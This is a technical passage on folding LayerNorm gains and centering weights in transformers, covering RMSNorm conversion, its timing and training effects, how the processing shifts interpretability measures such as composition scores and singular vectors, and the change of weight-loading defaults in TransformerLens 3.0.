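The search visits a set of operations that Guo and colleagues call the zero-mean graph. Sums can be centered term by term, because subtracting the mean from each term removes the mean of the total. Centering the parts of a concatenation separately, however, can change the result. Joining (1, 1) and (3, 3) gives (1, 1, 3, 3), which LayerNorm turns into (−1, −1, 1, 1), but centering the two parts first would leave only zeros.

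Walking back separately from each norm would repeat a lot of work, so their program makes one forward pass. For every intermediate result, it records whether centering can give that result zero mean and which layers would have to be centered. It marks a sum as centerable only if every term is, and it merges the terms' lists of layers. When it reaches a LayerNorm whose input is centerable, it records the norm as foldable, along with the input's list of layers.

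### The search on one GPT-2 block

*Deep Dive Into GPT-2* prints the modules of the Hugging Face version of the model. Each block has a LayerNorm `ln_1`, an attention module with `c_attn` (the queries, keys and values together) and `c_proj` (the output matrix W_O), a second LayerNorm `ln_2`, and an MLP with `c_fc` (W_in) and its own `c_proj` (W_out). Modular's *Transformer block* shows that each component adds its output to the residual stream. The search for `ln_2` in the first block follows.

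1. The input to `ln_2` is a sum of the attention output and the stream from before the block, so the search follows both.
2. On the attention branch it first meets a dropout layer. At inference, dropout multiplies by 1, so the search continues. Next comes `c_proj`, a linear layer, which it marks for centering. The branch ends there, and the search never reaches the softmax inside the attention block.
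3. On the stream branch it meets another dropout layer and then the sum of the token embedding `wte` and the position embedding `wpe`. Guo and colleagues do not count embedding tables as linear layers, so the search fails.

Since the stream starts with the embeddings, the search from each of GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms ends at the same two embedding tables, so none of them can be folded under the strict rules. With an *auxiliary centering*, the network subtracts the mean once, right after adding the embeddings, and the mean subtractions in all 25 LayerNorms become unnecessary. Every search that reaches this point now finds a vector with zero mean. The search from the final norm passes through the sums of all 12 blocks, marks 24 output matrices and succeeds.

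The strict count is zero because Guo and colleagues classify embedding lookup as linear, since it is the same as multiplying W_E by a one-hot vector. Centering the rows of W_E and W_pos in advance, as Jiang and colleagues do, also removes the one added subtraction. As with folding, W_E must first be copied, because GPT-2 also uses it as the unembedding.

Finding every upstream layer is not sufficient, because centering a layer also affects other components that use its output, and some of those may depend on the mean. Guo and colleagues therefore add a stricter criterion, which requires that the edited outputs, traced forward, reach only LayerNorms. Nanda's SoLU models with an RMSNorm before the unembedding would fail it. Tracing back from each LayerNorm that takes the stream as input succeeds once the embeddings are centered, but the centering would change the input to the final RMSNorm.

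### BERT and the missing gain

BERT applies LayerNorm after the sum. In the BERT code in xmodaler, an open-source library, each component applies its output matrix and dropout, adds its input, and then applies LayerNorm. The first of BERT's 25 norms acts on the sum of the embeddings and fails the strict test, as in GPT-2. The other 24 pass because each acts on the sum of a term from an output matrix and the output of the previous LayerNorm, which the search treats as having zero mean. Adding an auxiliary centering after the embeddings makes all 25 pass.

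| Model | LayerNorms | Foldable by the strict rules | Foldable with auxiliary centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| BERT | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| ViT | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Phi | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| OPT | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| VMamba | 51 | 0 | 36 |

The claim that all LayerNorms in the first six models can be folded thus depends on auxiliary centering. BLOOM's total of six LayerNorms fits a model with two blocks, far smaller than any released BLOOM model. VMamba is an image model without attention.

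Another problem for BERT is that Guo and colleagues leave LayerNorm's gain and bias out of their formulas. A LayerNorm's output has zero mean before the gain, but generally not after it. With the gain (2, 1, 0.5, 1), the normalized vector (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) becomes (2.83, 0, −0.71, 0), whose mean is 0.53. If the next component adds the centered output (1, −1, −1, 1), the sum still has mean 0.53, so LayerNorm gives (1.54, −0.71, −1.04, 0.22) while RMSNorm gives (1.73, −0.45, −0.77, 0.45).

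In GPT-2 the gain causes no such trouble because a norm's output goes only into reading weights, whereas in BERT it also continues along the stream into the next norm. Jiang and colleagues had already concluded in an appendix that a post-norm model with gains and biases needs an explicit centering of the stream at every block. This subtraction must apply only to the copy that goes into the sum, since the next component takes the uncentered vector. It takes about as much computation as the subtraction it replaces, so the exact conversion has no benefit for a trained BERT. As with the order of folding and centering, a test on a freshly initialized model would miss the problem. Guo and colleagues report identical outputs for their converted models, including BERT, which can hold for a trained BERT only if the conversion also corrects for the gains.

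BLOOM has a LayerNorm directly after the embeddings, so the same problem occurs at the start of its stream. It can be solved there without extra computation at inference, because BLOOM adds no position vectors to the stream. Each token therefore has only one normalized embedding, which one can compute in advance, with gain and bias, and then center.

### How much time it saves

Guo and colleagues timed inference with GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, OPT and Phi on one A100 GPU, processing two texts of 1,024 tokens at a time. RMSNorm reduced inference time by 2% to 12%. They compared PyTorch's optimized LayerNorm with their own RMSNorm kernel, because they did not consider PyTorch's RMSNorm a strong enough baseline. With texts of 256 tokens, the savings were 2.5% to 5.9% on two types of GPU. The conversion took less than a fifth of a second. The time saved makes up for the conversion after 36 to 328 inference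 runs, depending on the model and GPU, which is more than the "few inference steps" they mention.

Some of these savings probably come from the kernel. Normalization time grows in proportion to text length, while attention time grows faster, so a faster norm should save a smaller share on long texts. Yet between 64 and 16,384 tokens, the saving rose from 2% to 25% for BERT and from 4% to 21% for GPT-2. For large models, Guo and colleagues found savings of 4.2% to 7.7% on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, whereas Jiang and colleagues put the total time spent on normalization below 1% for large GPT-3 models. The two groups used different kernels and sequence lengths, and neither timed the subtraction of the mean separately.

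### Dropout and training

Dropout, which sets random coordinates to zero during training and scales up the rest, breaks the equivalence because a zero-mean vector usually no longer has zero mean afterwards. GPT-2 applies dropout with probability 0.1 to the output of each `c_proj`. If the output is (2, 0, −2, 0) and dropout removes the third coordinate, the others are scaled by 1/0.9 and the result is (2.22, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm turns this into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and RMSNorm into (2, 0, 0, 0). GPT-2 also applies dropout to its attention weights, but this doesn't break the equivalence because the centered `c_proj` comes afterwards and its output has zero mean for any input. Dropout is off at inference, so a model trained with it still converts exactly.

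Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem in ViT by training with the DeiT recipe, which doesn't use dropout. DeiT does skip whole blocks at random, but this keeps the mean at zero. They also propose subtracting the mean again after dropout, which restores exactness but adds some computation. Their compressed form has zero mean by construction, even with dropout, but it produces a different vector from the LayerNorm model. In the example, setting the third of the three stored coordinates to zero gives (2.22, 0, 0), which represents (2.22, 0, 0, −2.22).

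Guo and colleagues tested how much the inexactness matters by training three versions of several models, with LayerNorm, ordinary RMSNorm, or RMSNorm and centered weights.

| Task and measure | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm, centered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news texts (AG News), test accuracy | 85.21% | 76.57% | 85.12% |
| Classifying images (ImageNet-100), test accuracy | 57.27% | 57.08% | 57.77% |
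| GPT-3 architecture on WikiText-103, test perplexity | 428.30 | 459.94 | 409.28 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3 Medium on Alpaca, test loss | 0.2553 | 0.2526 | 0.2430 |

Only the news classifier shows a large gap. Averaged over five random seeds, ordinary RMSNorm trailed by almost nine points, with a standard deviation of 1.77. On a translation task (Multi30K), the version with centered weights ended slightly behind LayerNorm and ahead of ordinary RMSNorm. On the image task, averaged over three seeds, the versions differ by less than one point. The language models in the third row have perplexities above 400, which indicates that they learned very little, so that row is weak evidence about models of practical quality.

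Guo and colleagues pre-trained a LayerNorm model with 350 million parameters for three epochs on WikiText-103, then fine-tuned it for one epoch on the Alpaca instruction data in three ways. The first run kept LayerNorm, the second switched to RMSNorm and kept centering the weights, and the third switched to RMSNorm, centered the weights once and then let them change freely. The perplexities were 1.29, 1.28 and 1.29, so the choice made almost no difference. Without dropout or rounding, the first two runs would have produced the same model, so the second run's lower loss came from broken equivalence or from chance. They advise converting only after training when the results must match LayerNorm exactly.

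### Why a trained Llama does not become a LayerNorm model

Replacing the norms in a trained RMSNorm model such as Llama with LayerNorms would change what the network computes, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream. In these models that mean is nonzero, and the model's components can use it.

Jiang and colleagues point out that their converted models differ from Llama in this respect, although both can run on the same inference code. A converted model can be converted back by replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm and adding an arbitrary constant to every entry of a row of W_O or W_out. The constant can differ between rows and can even be random, because LayerNorm removes whatever it adds to the stream. This works only if the weights that write to the stream were centered to begin with.

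A trained Llama has an exact LayerNorm counterpart with one more stream coordinate. After folding the gains, the conversion uses a d × (d + 1) matrix Q whose rows are orthonormal and each sum to zero. For d = 2, the rows can be (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6. The conversion multiplies every writing matrix by Q from the right and every reading matrix by Qᵀ from the left. The new stream vector xQ has the same length as x and a mean of zero, so LayerNorm only divides. Its scale averages over d + 1 coordinates instead of d, which a constant factor of √(d/(d + 1)) in the reading weights corrects (neglecting ε). Llama-7B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, would become a LayerNorm model with 4,097.

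## 2024 to 2026: weight analyses that depend on folding

Folding the gains, centering the weights and even swapping the normalization layers leave a network's predictions unchanged, but they change quantities computed from the weight matrices, such as lengths, cosine similarities and singular values. Since 2024, several studies have used such quantities to rank neurons, attention heads or directions in the residual stream, so the rankings depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights each study used.

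### What processing preserves and what it changes

The table compares a LayerNorm model's raw weights with the same model after the default loading steps of 2022.

| Quantity | After processing |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | same |
| Logits | same after folding; centering W_U shifts all logits at a position by one number |
| Attention scores and attention patterns | same |
| Neuron activations | same |
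| Scale σ(x) at each normalization layer | same |
| Stream vectors and component outputs | lose their mean; head outputs also lose the constant from the value bias |
| Lengths of weight vectors, norms of matrices | different |
| Cosine similarities between weight vectors | different |
| Singular values and singular vectors | different |
| Composition scores between heads | different |

Folding can change norms, cosines and singular vectors because they are computed from the weights alone. It does not change attention patterns or neuron activations, which come from running the model on text.

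Suppose an MLP neuron in an early layer writes the row (3, 1, −1, 1) to a four-dimensional residual stream, and a later neuron has the raw input column (1, 2, −1, 0) behind a LayerNorm with the gain (2, 1, 0.5, 1). The cosine similarity between the output row and the input column is a common measure of how strongly the first neuron can drive the second.

| Weights | Output row | Input column | Dot product | Cosine |
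|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (3, 1, −1, 1) | (1, 2, −1, 0) | 6 | 0.71 |
| Gain folded | (3, 1, −1, 1) | (2, 2, −0.5, 0) | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Gain folded, column centered | (3, 1, −1, 1) | (1.125, 1.125, −1.375, −0.875) | 5 | 0.63 |
| Both centered | (2, 0, −2, 0) | (1.125, 1.125, −1.375, −0.875) | 5 | 0.78 |

All four rows of the table describe the same network. The raw cosine also depends on the arbitrary split of scale between the gain and the matrix. Halving the first gain (and the first entry of β) and doubling the first row of W_in raises the raw cosine from 0.71 to 0.87, while the cosine in the table's last row stays at 0.78. In an RMSNorm model, the all-ones direction can affect the neuron, so the correct value is 0.85, computed with the gain folded and nothing centered.

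### Neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated activations over a large amount of text to find neurons that behave alike in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Folding does not change these activations, so the raw weights would have given the same list of universal neurons. The paper also uses weight norms and input biases to describe what sets these neurons apart, and folding changes both.

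The analysis in the 2024 paper *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* depends on the weights more directly. The paper describes entropy neurons, which have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on any particular logit. They work mainly through the final normalization layer. A longer stream vector has a larger σ(x), which shrinks the logits and makes the prediction less confident.

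In a LayerNorm model, an analyst needs processed weights to check either the length of a neuron's output row or the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The part of the row along the all-ones direction adds to its length but cannot raise σ(x). The raw unembedding lacks the final norm's gain, so a direct effect calculated from it can be wrong.

### How centering changes a composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021 to measure how much of one head's output a later head can use. The later head can take it up through its queries, its keys or its values, which they called Q-, K- and V-composition. For a matrix W that writes to the stream and a matrix R that reads from it, the score in row-vector notation is

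C = ‖WR‖ / (‖W‖ ‖R‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For a head as the writer, W is W_V W_O. For K-composition, R is the matrix W_K W_Qᵀ of the later head, and for V-composition it is that head's W_V W_O.

Suppose R is already folded and centered. The projection P, which removes the mean, then leaves R unchanged, so PR = R. Centering the writer replaces W with WP, and the numerator stays the same:

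(WP)R = W(PR) = WR

The denominator shrinks, however. Each row of W is the sum of a part along the all-ones direction and a part perpendicular to it, so the squares of their lengths add up. If a fraction p of ‖W‖² lies along the all-ones direction, then ‖WP‖² = (1 − p)‖W‖², and the score becomes

C_centered = C / √(1 − p)

In the two-neuron example, the output row (3, 1, −1, 1) has squared length 12, of which 4 lies along the all-ones direction, so p = 1/3. The score rises by a factor of 1.225, from 0.63 to 0.78.

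| Fraction p of the writer's squared norm along the all-ones direction | Factor by which C grows |
|---|---|
| 1/768 (average for random directions in GPT-2 small) | 1.0007 |
| 0.05 | 1.026 |
| 0.2 | 1.118 |
| 0.5 | 1.414 |

Because p differs between writers, centering can change the ranking of the writers that feed one reader. Before centering, a writer with a score of 0.100 and p = 0 ranks above one with a score of 0.095 and p = 0.2. Centering raises the second writer's score to 0.106, so it ranks first.

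Leaving both matrices uncentered causes a larger error, because it adds a false connection to the numerator. If a fraction q of ‖R‖² also lies along the all-ones direction, the two all-ones parts contribute a term of size √(pq)‖W‖‖R‖ to the product. A writer and a reader that share only this direction would then score √(pq), but their true score is zero because LayerNorm deletes this direction before the reader receives its input. With p = q = 0.2, the false score is 0.2, while two randomly oriented matrices in a 768-dimensional stream typically score about 1/√768 = 0.036.

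For V-composition, centering can also change the numerator. The reader R is the product W_V W_O of the later head, which includes that head's own writing matrix, so centering W_O removes part of the product WR as well as part of ‖R‖.

### Raw and processed weights compared in GPT-2 small

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, proposes an alternative to the composition score. The main results use raw weights, and an appendix compares scores from raw and processed weights to test how much processing changes each measure.

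The alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights. In GPT-2 small, each of a head's matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O determines a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The projection kernel compares two such subspaces by finding the pair of directions, one from each, with the smallest angle between them, then the next such pair at right angles to the first, and so on. The kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these 64 angles. Identical subspaces score 64, perpendicular ones 0, and random ones about 64²/768 = 5.3.

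Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both measures between earlier heads' outputs and later heads' queries, keys and values, and kept the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each of the three. They then repeated this after folding the LayerNorms and centering the writing weights. The other two default steps, centering the unembedding and moving the value biases, do not affect either measure.

| Output of the earlier head paired with | Projection kernel: pairs in both top 20s | Composition score: pairs in both top 20s |
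|---|---|---|
| Queries | 19 | 1 |
| Keys | 20 | 4 |
| Values | 18 | 11 |
| Total of 60 | 57 | 16 |

The projection kernel computed from raw weights had an average correlation of 0.989 with the one computed from processed weights, across all 10,296 pairs of heads and all 16 ways of pairing the four kinds of matrix. For the composition score, the lowest correlation was 0.546. Processing also raised the composition score for pairs of query matrices and pairs of key matrices in layers 1 and 2.

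Pairings that involve only queries and keys changed more than pairings of values and outputs, and Yamagiwa and colleagues do not settle why. Part of the reason may be that the gain multiplies W_Q W_Kᵀ on both sides but W_V W_O on only one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they found the same pattern with the projection kernel, which uses W_Q or W_K alone, so each matrix includes the gain only once.

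The projection kernel is not exactly invariant to folding. Between two single vectors it is the squared cosine, which rises from 0.50 with raw weights to 0.60 with processed ones in the two-neuron example. The kernel was stable when measured on GPT-2 small, evidently because the gains and centering tilt that model's 64-dimensional subspaces only a little. Another model's gains could tilt them more. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, but they compared raw and processed weights only on GPT-2 small.

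Much of the composition score's sensitivity to processing, which they count as a limitation of the score, comes from the raw weights. Unlike a processed score, a raw score depends on the arbitrary split of scale between gain and matrix. If so, 44 of the 60 strongest connections in the raw ranking placed that high because of parameters that mean little without the gain and the centering.

Their second objection is also weaker than it looks. It is that inserting an invertible matrix A and its inverse between a writer and a reader leaves their product unchanged but generally changes the composition score. However, most choices of A would change the length of the stream vector, and therefore σ(x) and the model's behavior. Only rotations and an overall factor leave the behavior unchanged, and neither changes the composition score.

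Their remaining objection, which applies with or without processing, is that the composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few dominant directions can outweigh the overlap of the rest.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well the two measures find meaningful connections, but only on raw weights. They used 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, all of which had been assigned a function by earlier research on a known task. Most of these heads help complete sentences such as "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They checked whether high-scoring pairs contained these heads. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. Processing the weights replaces most of the composition score's top pairs, so its result could be quite different with processed weights, and the size of the projection kernel's lead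 is uncertain.

### The composition score on processed weights

Wang applied the composition score to attention heads, individual neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Before computing any scores, he folded the gain and the centering into each model's reading weights and centered its writing weights.

His stated reason is that the norms of the writing matrices should include only what some reader could receive. He also writes that centering the writers doesn't change any coupling (his word for the score). That is true of the numerator when the reader is a neuron, a query or a key, but his formula divides by the writer's norm, so centering increases the score by a factor of 1/√(1 − p). For V-composition, the numerator can change as well. His published numbers are not affected, because he computed all of them from centered writers, but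 someone who took the remark literally and skipped centering would get different numbers.

The difference matters because Wang judges each pair of heads by how far its squared score lies from chance. He proves that randomly rotating either matrix gives an average squared score of exactly 1/d, and he gives a formula for the standard deviation. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation is 1/36 of that average. If that pair had a squared score of exactly 1/d with an uncentered writer and p = 0.2, centering would raise the score by a quarter, or 9 standard deviations. Even p = 0.053 would be enough for the score to cross the threshold of 2 standard deviations that he uses for calling two heads strongly coupled.

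Centering also restricts every reader and writer to the 767 dimensions perpendicular to the all-ones direction, so the chance level for random orientations is 1/767 rather than 1/768. For the same pair of heads, this shifts the result by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is negligible.

In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs have K-composition scores at least 2 standard deviations above chance, and 34% have scores at least 2 below. For V-composition, the figures are 25% above and 65% below. A randomly initialized model of the same shape has about 2% on each side. Its gains are all 1, so folding them changes nothing, and they can affect the scores only as training changes them. Wang also followed two Pythia models through training. Comparing checkpoints this way requires folding each one with its own gains, or the results will omit changes in the gains.

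Processing the weights seems to help the composition score find known connections. In the top-20 lists from raw weights, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the composition score picked out fewer links between previous-token heads and induction heads than the projection kernel did. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On Wang's processed weights, a well-known previous-token head in layer 4 has the highest K-composition score with each of the five induction heads he identified. The two studies select pairs differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

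Both studies also found connections between distant layers in the processed weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that distant layers were connected only through values in the raw ranking, but also through queries and keys after processing. Wang found links for 6.4% of head pairs in adjacent layers and 12.5% of head pairs eleven layers apart.

The score for a pair of neurons is the absolute cosine between the earlier neuron's output row and the later neuron's folded, centered input column. GPT-2 small has about 623 million such pairs. Random directions would give 14 pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, and Wang counted 140,927. He then ran the model on ordinary text and measured how strongly the two neurons' activations correlated in each pair. The median absolute correlation was 0.31 for the 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, and 0.03 for random pairs. Using raw weights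 would change the cosines, and so which pairs were selected, but not the activations used to test them.

Wang also used his head-to-head scores to divide the heads of GPT-2 small into five groups, one of which has 30 heads, including all five induction heads. He replaced the averaged value vectors of these 30 heads with their means over a text sample, then tested how well the model could copy a repeated block of random tokens. He measured copying by the drop in loss from the block's first occurrence to its second, and the replacement reduced this drop by 94.7%. The same replacement in random sets with the same number of heads in each layer reduced it by a median of 1.9%. Replacing the vectors with their means gives the same result with raw or processed weights, so only the choice of the 30 heads depends on processing.

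### Directions that many components share

Wang also looked for the directions of the residual stream that attention heads use most. For a unit vector v, he sums its squared scores with the W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O of every head and with the embedding and unembedding matrices, a total of 579 matrices in GPT-2 small. The directions with the highest sums are the leading eigenvectors of a d × d matrix built from the weights.

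Centering all 579 matrices gives the all-ones direction a total of exactly zero, so it cannot rank near the top of the list. In uncentered weights, its total would be the sum of the fractions p over all the matrices. If p averaged only 2%, the total would be 11.6, compared with an average of 579/768 = 0.75 over all 768 directions. The all-ones direction could then rank near the top even though no component of the network can use it.

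Of the ten leading directions, Wang chose the two whose scores with position information are highest relative to their scores with token information, because copying a repeated sequence depends on position. Removing these two directions from the stream at every layer reduced copying ability by 92.3% in GPT-2 small and by 82% to 96% across six models, compared with 0% to 3% for two random directions. The chosen directions are perpendicular to the all-ones direction, so removing them has the same effect on a raw stream vector as on a centered one.

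### Singular vectors in an image model

*From Weights to Concepts*, by Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, applies folding to the image-and-text model CLIP. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer with a LayerNorm before every component and before the final projection. To describe what a head does without running it on images, Gentile and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of its W_V W_O. Each pair of singular vectors matches an input direction with an output direction, and the singular value is the strength of the pair.

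Before the decomposition, they folded and centered the reading weights and centered the rows of W_O to limit the analysis to directions that the model can use. Because of the centering, the coordinates of every singular vector with a nonzero singular value sum to zero.

The gain scales a head's input, but folding it in can also change the head's strongest output direction. Ignoring centering, suppose a head maps the first stream coordinate to the output (1, 1) and the second to (1.5, −1.5). These outputs are perpendicular, so their lengths, 1.41 and 2.12, are the singular values, and the strongest output direction is (1, −1). If the gains are 2 and 1, the folded head maps the first coordinate to (2, 2), which has length 2.83, and the strongest output direction becomes (1, 1).

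Gentile and colleagues studied the last four layers of an openly available CLIP model, which have 16 heads each and 64 singular vectors per head, for a total of 4,096 vectors. For each vector, they searched a large list of words and phrases for a small set whose CLIP text embeddings add up to approximately the vector's direction. The set for one vector in the last layer included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and the set for one in the layer before included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

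To make the model rely less on image backgrounds, they then had a language model rate how strongly each vector's phrases relate to backgrounds or locations, and set the singular values of the highly rated vectors to zero. Because this edit changes the folded weights, one has to divide row i of the edited W_V by γ_i before putting it into a checkpoint that still has its gains. Otherwise the model will apply the gain twice.

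Before a singular vector can be compared with text, it has to pass through the final LayerNorm and the projection into the space shared by images and text. Gentile and colleagues apply the complete LayerNorm to the vector, including the bias β. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly apply GPT-2's final LayerNorm to a head's weight matrices and compare the result with the unembedding to find the tokens associated with the head.

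Applying LayerNorm to a singular vector treats a weight vector as a complete stream vector. A singular vector has no fixed sign, since negating both vectors of a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, but adding β means that the outputs for the two signs are not exact opposites. With γ = (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and β = (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1), LayerNorm turns (2, 0, −2, 0) into (2.93, 0, −0.71, −0.1) and the negated vector into (−2.73, 0, 0.71, −0.1). This asymmetry is small when β is small compared with the normalized vector. Folding avoids it by putting only P diag(γ) into the projection and treating the contribution of β as a separate constant. Gentile and colleagues also subtract the average image embedding after the projection, which may cancel part of the constant.

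To map a set of phrases back to a stream vector, they leave out the LayerNorm, because undoing its gain and bias gave worse results in their tests. They use only the pseudo-inverse of the projection, which is not square and so has no exact inverse. The reconstructed stream vectors therefore lack the correction for the final gain, although the original singular vectors received it when they were projected.

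Gentile and colleagues compared singular vectors before and after further training on pictures of flowers, pets and birds, and found that the training mostly changed the strength of existing directions. They trained only W_V and W_O, so the gains did not change. If the gains had also been trained, part of what the model learned could have gone into them, and a comparison of raw matrices would not have shown that part.

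## How software handles folded weights, and the change of default in 2026

From 2022 on, anyone who loaded GPT-2 into TransformerLens with the standard call got folded and centered weights. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, has a new loader that leaves every weight as it is in the checkpoint. Folding and centering now take a second call. Two researchers who look up the same matrix in the same model with the same library can therefore get different numbers.

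### The new loader

The old loader copied a model's weights into TransformerLens' own implementation of the transformer. The maintainers had to fit every new architecture into that implementation, and any difference from the code in Hugging Face's library, which most people use to run open models, could become a bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the replacement, TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's own code and attaches hooks, the points where a researcher can record or change an activation. Larson, the primary maintainer of TransformerLens since February 2026, counts 48 supported architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

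He doesn't argue separately for raw weights, but they fit the design. The maintainers test each architecture by comparing the wrapped model's outputs with the original's, which is simplest when the weights are identical.

To get the old behavior, a researcher loads the model with `boot_transformers` and then calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. This call performs the old loader's four default steps, each of which can be turned off separately. With `no_processing=True`, it restores the old hook names but does not change the weights.

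The call overwrites the model's weights, so recovering the originals requires reloading the model. TransformerLens's maintainers warn against calling it twice because that repeats the centering, although this changes nothing in exact arithmetic, since the means are already zero. Folding twice would produce the wrong weights, diag(γ²)W, if the normalization layer still held its old gain.

The loaded model's `compatibility_mode` attribute does not reliably show whether the weights are folded, because the second call sets it to true before TransformerLens processes any weights, even with `no_processing=True`. The column sums of W_in are a more reliable sign. In a LayerNorm model with folded and centered weights, every column sums to zero, apart from rounding.

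The old loader still works in all 3.x versions, and Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. Old notebooks therefore keep their folded weights until someone switches them to the new loader. TransformerLens' migration guide lists W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O among the parts of the interface that stay the same, and describes the second call as optional for code that uses only those parts. The matrices keep their names and shapes, but their values change. The new loader has a method that computes composition scores for all pairs of heads. The method's entry in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* does not mention folding, although processing replaces most of the top-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small.

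### When to use which

The documentation of TransformerLens has a table of common tasks with the recommended setting for each.

| Task | Recommended setting | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, direct logit attribution | processed | raw weights give wrong attributions |
| Norms of stream vectors | processed | centering gives the stream a meaningful zero |
| Code that uses the old hook names | compatibility mode | the old names exist only in that mode |
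| Matching Hugging Face's logits | raw | folding changes the weights, so the logits differ |
| Generating text to compare with Hugging Face | raw | the same |
| Testing support for a new architecture | raw at first, with the old hook names | separates errors in the model code from errors in weight processing |

The reason in the fourth row is wrong. Folding changes the logits only through rounding, while centering the unembedding shifts them. A user who turns off only `center_unembed` gets folded weights and logits that match Hugging Face's. The reason in the fifth row is also wrong, because text generation depends on probabilities, which none of the steps changes. According to the loader's description in TransformerLens, generation, the most likely token and the loss are unaffected. There is still some reason to generate text with raw weights, because folded weights round differently in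 16-bit arithmetic and can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

The second row matters only for LayerNorm models, because TransformerLens skips the centering of writing weights in RMSNorm models, so those models' stream vectors are the same in both settings.

### Whether raw weights give wrong attributions

The logit lens applies the final norm and W_U to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens the model favors at that point. Like direct logit attribution, it needs the final norm's gain, which folding has already put into W_U. A researcher with raw weights can apply the gain by hand and get exactly the same result.

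The stream vector from the earlier example, x = (3, 1, −1, 1), is the sum of two component outputs, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (2, 0, 0, 2). The final norm has the gain (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and the scale is √2. The token's raw column of W_U is (1, 2, −1, 0). Applying the norm by hand means centering each output, dividing by √2, multiplying by the gain and taking the dot product with the raw column. The second output becomes (1, −1, −1, 1) after centering and (2, −1, −0.5, 1) after the gain. Its dot product with the column is 0.5, and dividing by √2 gives 0.354.

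| Method | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Raw column, division by σ(x) only | 2.828 | 1.414 |
| Raw column, centering and division | 2.828 | 0 |
| Raw column, centering, division and gain | 3.182 | 0.354 |
| Folded and centered column, division | 3.182 | 0.354 |

The last two rows agree, so the raw weights work as well as the processed ones once the calculation includes the whole norm. The bias β adds a constant to the logit, and this constant belongs to neither component. An analyst can also center over the vocabulary by hand, as with Gemma 2.

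The warning in the table holds for the library's own tools. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, the formula that attributes logits to individual neurons centers each neuron's output row and divides by the recorded scale, but omits the gain. With a raw column of W_U, it gives the result in the second row of the table. The formula accepts any direction in place of the token's column, so a user of raw weights can pass (2, 2, −0.5, 0), the column multiplied by the gain, and get the correct 0.354.

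These tools were written when the old loader was the only one. In early 2026, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* still had a warning that the class would not work with models from any other source. The 3.0 code accepts models from the new loader, whose weights are raw by default.

Other software needs folding turned off. The tuned lens refines the logit lens by first passing each layer's stream vector through a small trained transformation. A Tuned Lens tutorial loads GPT-2 without folding because the lens applies the final norm itself. If W_U already contained the gain, the lens could apply it twice.

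A correct attribution may not match the effect of removing a component, because removal also changes the scale. In the example, the logit's weight term is 3.536. Without the second component, the stream is (1, 1, −1, −1), the scale falls from √2 to 1, and the weight term rises to 4.5. The component's attribution is +0.354, but its presence lowers the logit by 0.964.

Baroni and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-2 small. Averaged over all attention heads, direct logit attribution differed by about 50% from the effect of removing a head's output from the final residual stream. Folding cannot reduce this error, because it leaves LayerNorm's division in place. The gap disappeared only in their models without LayerNorm.

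### The argument over defaults

Nanda argued for folding by default in TransformerLens' *Further Comments*, writing that "it never makes sense to think of W and w_ln as separate objects", where w_ln is the gain. His example of a common mistake is to calculate a neuron's input by multiplying the stream vector by W_in and forgetting the norm. With raw weights, this omits the gain, the centering and the division by σ(x), whereas with folded and centered weights it omits only the division. Because the split between gain and matrix is arbitrary, no analysis of the weights is better done with the raw matrix alone.

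Nanda thought one can mostly treat the scale as a constant, because it applies to the whole stream at a token position. He made an exception for a circuit that accounts for a good fraction of the stream's norm, like the second component in the example above, which makes up half of the stream.

But a processed model no longer matches the one everybody else uses. Its logits have a different average, and in a LayerNorm model its residual stream vectors differ too, so activations and trained add-ons don't carry over between the two without conversion. Folding also isn't valid in every architecture. A loader that folds by default needs the right exception for every output norm, capped logit and unusual position embedding, and with 48 architectures there are many chances to miss one. The January 2025 code, for example, had a function that centered the unembedding without checking whether the logits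 were capped.

A mismatch with Hugging Face can also look like a bug when nothing is wrong. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, an index of public bug trackers, lists a TransformerLens report, number 615, that the library's output for Llama 3 was not identical to Hugging Face's. The title gives no cause and is not evidence of a folding error, since the logits could also differ because of rounding or because the old loader centered the unembedding by default for Llama models.

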